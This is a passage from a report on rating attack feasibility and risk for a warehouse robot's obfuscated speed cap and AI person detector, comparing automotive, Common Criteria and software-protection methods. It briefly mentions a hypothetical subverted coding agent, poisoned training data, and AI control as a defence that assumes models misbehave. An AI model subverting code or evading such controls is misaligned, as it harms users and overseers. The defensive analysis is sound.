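The standard also rates harm to people's safety, finances and privacy and to the operation of the vehicle, then uses a table to combine the harm and feasibility ratings into a risk value. Breier and Hou give most of the following example values. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) also gives a risk value of 4 for major harm with high feasibility, and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives 3 for moderate harm with high feasibility.

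| Impact | Risk if feasibility is very low | Risk if feasibility is high |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | 3 |
| Major | 1 | 4 |
| Severe | 2 | 5 |

If a collision at 2.0 m/s counts as severe, better analysis tools raise the risk value of a patched speed cap from 2 to 5. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly act on values of 3 and above. Such a company would not have acted on this risk before the tools improved, but would have to treat it as urgent afterwards.

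Neither rating includes the time it takes to discover the attack. Elapsed time is counted only until the attack works, and discovery may come months later. This matters because people tend to notice the less dangerous faults first. In an invented example, one altered update stops every robot for two hours, and another lets robots pass people too fast, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious injury each day. The chance that the second update has seriously injured anyone is 0.5% if it is discovered after five days and 26% if it is discovered after 300 days.

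An assessor who considers only the first day would probably rank the stopped robots higher. Assessors can correct for this by writing an estimated time to discovery next to each attack path and rating the harm over that whole period. The estimate should include the clean-up. In the nine months that Banerjee and Aarne imagine for their subverted coding agent, a manufacturer that updates its software every two weeks would ship about 20 releases and have to check them all.

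Finding faults sooner therefore lowers the risk even if it doesn't make the attack harder. In the example, a nightly comparison of recorded speeds with the specification would cut the chance of an injury from 26% to 0.1%.

### Choosing a treatment

The manufacturer can avoid the risk by keeping its robots out of aisles where people walk, or share it by buying insurance, which pays for an injury but doesn't prevent one. It can also retain the risk, but under the standard it should then give its reason in writing. Most of the work goes into reducing risks.

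Suppose the manufacturer can afford either a stronger obfuscator or a separate braking circuit that stops the robot before it reaches a person. The obfuscator is meant to lower the feasibility of an attack. If it works, the risk value is 2, but if better tools defeat it, the value returns to 5. The circuit lowers the impact, because tampering with the cap would then cause emergency stops and late crates instead of injuries. If that counts as moderate, the risk value is at most 3 even when the attack is easy. The circuit looks like the better purchase unless the manufacturer is confident that analysis tools won't defeat the obfuscator during the robot's lifetime.

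For learned models, Rescorla describes a similar preference. He writes that current best practice with AI agents is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control and list it as one of their four defences. It accepts that nobody may ever be certain of a model's integrity. They consider all four, including auditing data and models, significantly underdeveloped, so a manufacturer shouldn't give itself much credit for having one.

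If the manufacturer retains a risk because its code is obfuscated, the written reason should be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "An expert with this month's best tools needs at least six months to find the threshold." The next assessor can test that claim, but not one as vague as "The code is well protected."

Breier and Hou would reopen a decision when the design changes, when a new kind of attacker becomes relevant, or when somebody publishes an attack on a similar component. For obfuscated code, the release of a much stronger AI model should also prompt a review. An annual review would be too slow, because two successive models in 2026 were only a few months apart but performed very differently on protected programs. Having each new model analyse an old release of the robot's software might cost little.

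### Methods for software, AI and industrial control

Specialists in software protection have proposed a method of their own. Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023), in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, adapt a US standard for managing IT risks to man-at-the-end attacks. It has four phases:

- Framing sets out the situation, including the assets and the likely attackers.
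- Assessment identifies the threats and weaknesses, the possible harm and its likelihood.
- Mitigation selects and applies protections.
- Monitoring checks that the protections still work.

Basile and colleagues expect obfuscation only to delay attackers, so monitoring is essential. Their method goes further than the car standard in choosing between protections, a task that requires knowledge few software companies have.

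In a European project with three companies that sell software protection, they built a prototype that automates part of this work for mobile apps. Three experts from the project judged early versions, and two outside experts joined them to judge the final one. Their verdict was mostly positive. The five opinions are encouraging, but they show only that experts find the tool's advice sensible, not that apps protected on its advice last longer against attackers.

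Basile and colleagues also say that companies that sell protection tools and the companies that buy them often don't trust each other enough to share their code. The buyer can't see how the protection works and the seller can't see what it is protecting, so neither is in a good position to estimate the delay, whatever scoring scheme they use.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, with real cases and possible countermeasures. It would help the robot's manufacturer with the second step of its assessment, because engineers who think mainly about software might overlook poisoned training data or a tampered model from a public website. But it doesn't include a method for rating attacks, so the manufacturer can't use it to estimate how many weeks an attack on this particular person detector would take.

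*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is official guidance for operators of industrial plants from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The first of the guidance's four principles is to understand the particular risks that AI brings into a plant, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025).

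CISA's two examples of these risks are process models that drift over time and safety processes that are bypassed. The robot's person detector might get worse without any attack as the warehouse changes its lighting or uniforms, and a false message to the motors could bypass the speed cap. An assessment that considers only attackers would miss the drift. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, who mostly buy their systems, so it complements the manufacturer's own assessment.

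### What the scores leave out

A total of 27 is less certain than it looks. Common Criteria says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Breier and Hou cite criticism from the car industry by Greiner and colleagues, who report that the method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality. Analysts disagree especially about the window of opportunity. For the one-week attack on the robot, an analyst who considers access easy gets a total of 11 and would report high feasibility, while one who considers it difficult gets 20 and would report low feasibility.

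The usual reply is that without a scheme, the two analysts would still disagree, but nobody would know that they disagreed about access. This is a good argument for writing down the five levels, but a weaker one for adding them up. A report that gives only the total leaves out the individual levels, which show where analysts disagree. Breier and Hou hope that their stricter rules will make analysts more consistent, but they haven't yet tested this.

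These ratings can also understate the risk from insiders. Suppose that only a few engineers know how the manufacturer builds and signs the robot's software. An assessor might give an attack through that process 11 points for strictly confidential knowledge and 3 for proficiency, for a total of 14, which is medium feasibility. But one of those engineers already has the knowledge and skill, and could carry out the attack within hours. To rate insiders sensibly, the assessor has to assign points only for what each kind of attacker still lacks.

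A more basic objection is that past attacks are a poor basis for estimating the probability of the next one. Engineers can estimate how often a brake fails, but attackers change their behaviour in response to defences. Common Criteria concedes that, except at the extremes, it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from an attacker's motivation. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by itemis, which sells assessment software, explains that security ratings avoid probabilities for this reason. They instead rate the resources an attack requires, assuming that attackers choose the easiest path.

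That only partly answers the objection, because the manufacturer still has to decide whether a braking circuit is worth its price, which depends on whether anyone is likely to tamper with the cap. An easy attack that nobody wants to carry out gets the same feasibility rating as one that a hundred warehouse managers would pay for. In practice, assessors guess at motives when they decide which attackers to consider, and they should say so.

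For obfuscation, the most damaging criticism is that nobody has an accepted way to measure its strength. Common Criteria gives an example of a protection whose strength can be calculated, a PIN with at least four digits, all different and not in sequence. That leaves 5,026 possibilities in the worst case, and the system allows 60 attempts an hour, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. Anyone can check this calculation, and better software won't change the result as long as the limit on attempts holds. No comparable calculation exists for a flattened speed cap, so the 17 points for time, the largest number in the robot's score, have the least evidence to support them. Regano and colleagues report that researchers don't even agree on which aspects of a protection to evaluate, and that covering enough programs and protections with human experiments would probably cost too much.

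### Tests and ranges

Regano and colleagues add that companies which develop software protection rely instead on penetration tests, in which hired experts attack the product and report how far they got. Common Criteria evaluators also use these tests to check estimates made on paper. At the standard's strictest level, a product fails if a single successful attack scores 24 points or less.

The manufacturer learns more from such a test when it succeeds than when it fails. If the testers patch the robot's speed cap in nine days, the manufacturer knows that people with their skills and tools can do it within a month. With the other factors unchanged, the total is 14 and the feasibility is medium at best. If the testers give up after 20 days, the manufacturer knows only that one team didn't succeed in that time, which doesn't justify entering six months in the score.

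The test should also resemble the attack. A saboteur may use the newest AI agents and documents leaked by a repair company, so the testers should have both. If the manufacturer pays for a week of work with last year's tools, the report will probably make the system look safer than it is.

When a test leaves doubt, assessors can report a range. Suppose the testers estimate that a determined attacker would need between three days and four months. On the car standard's scale, that gives a total from 11 to 27 and, for a severe harm, a risk value from 2 to 5. If the braking circuit isn't installed, the manufacturer should either plan for a risk value of 5 and install it, or pay for a longer test to narrow the range. With the circuit in place, the risk value ranges only from 1 to 3, so a longer test may not be worth paying for.
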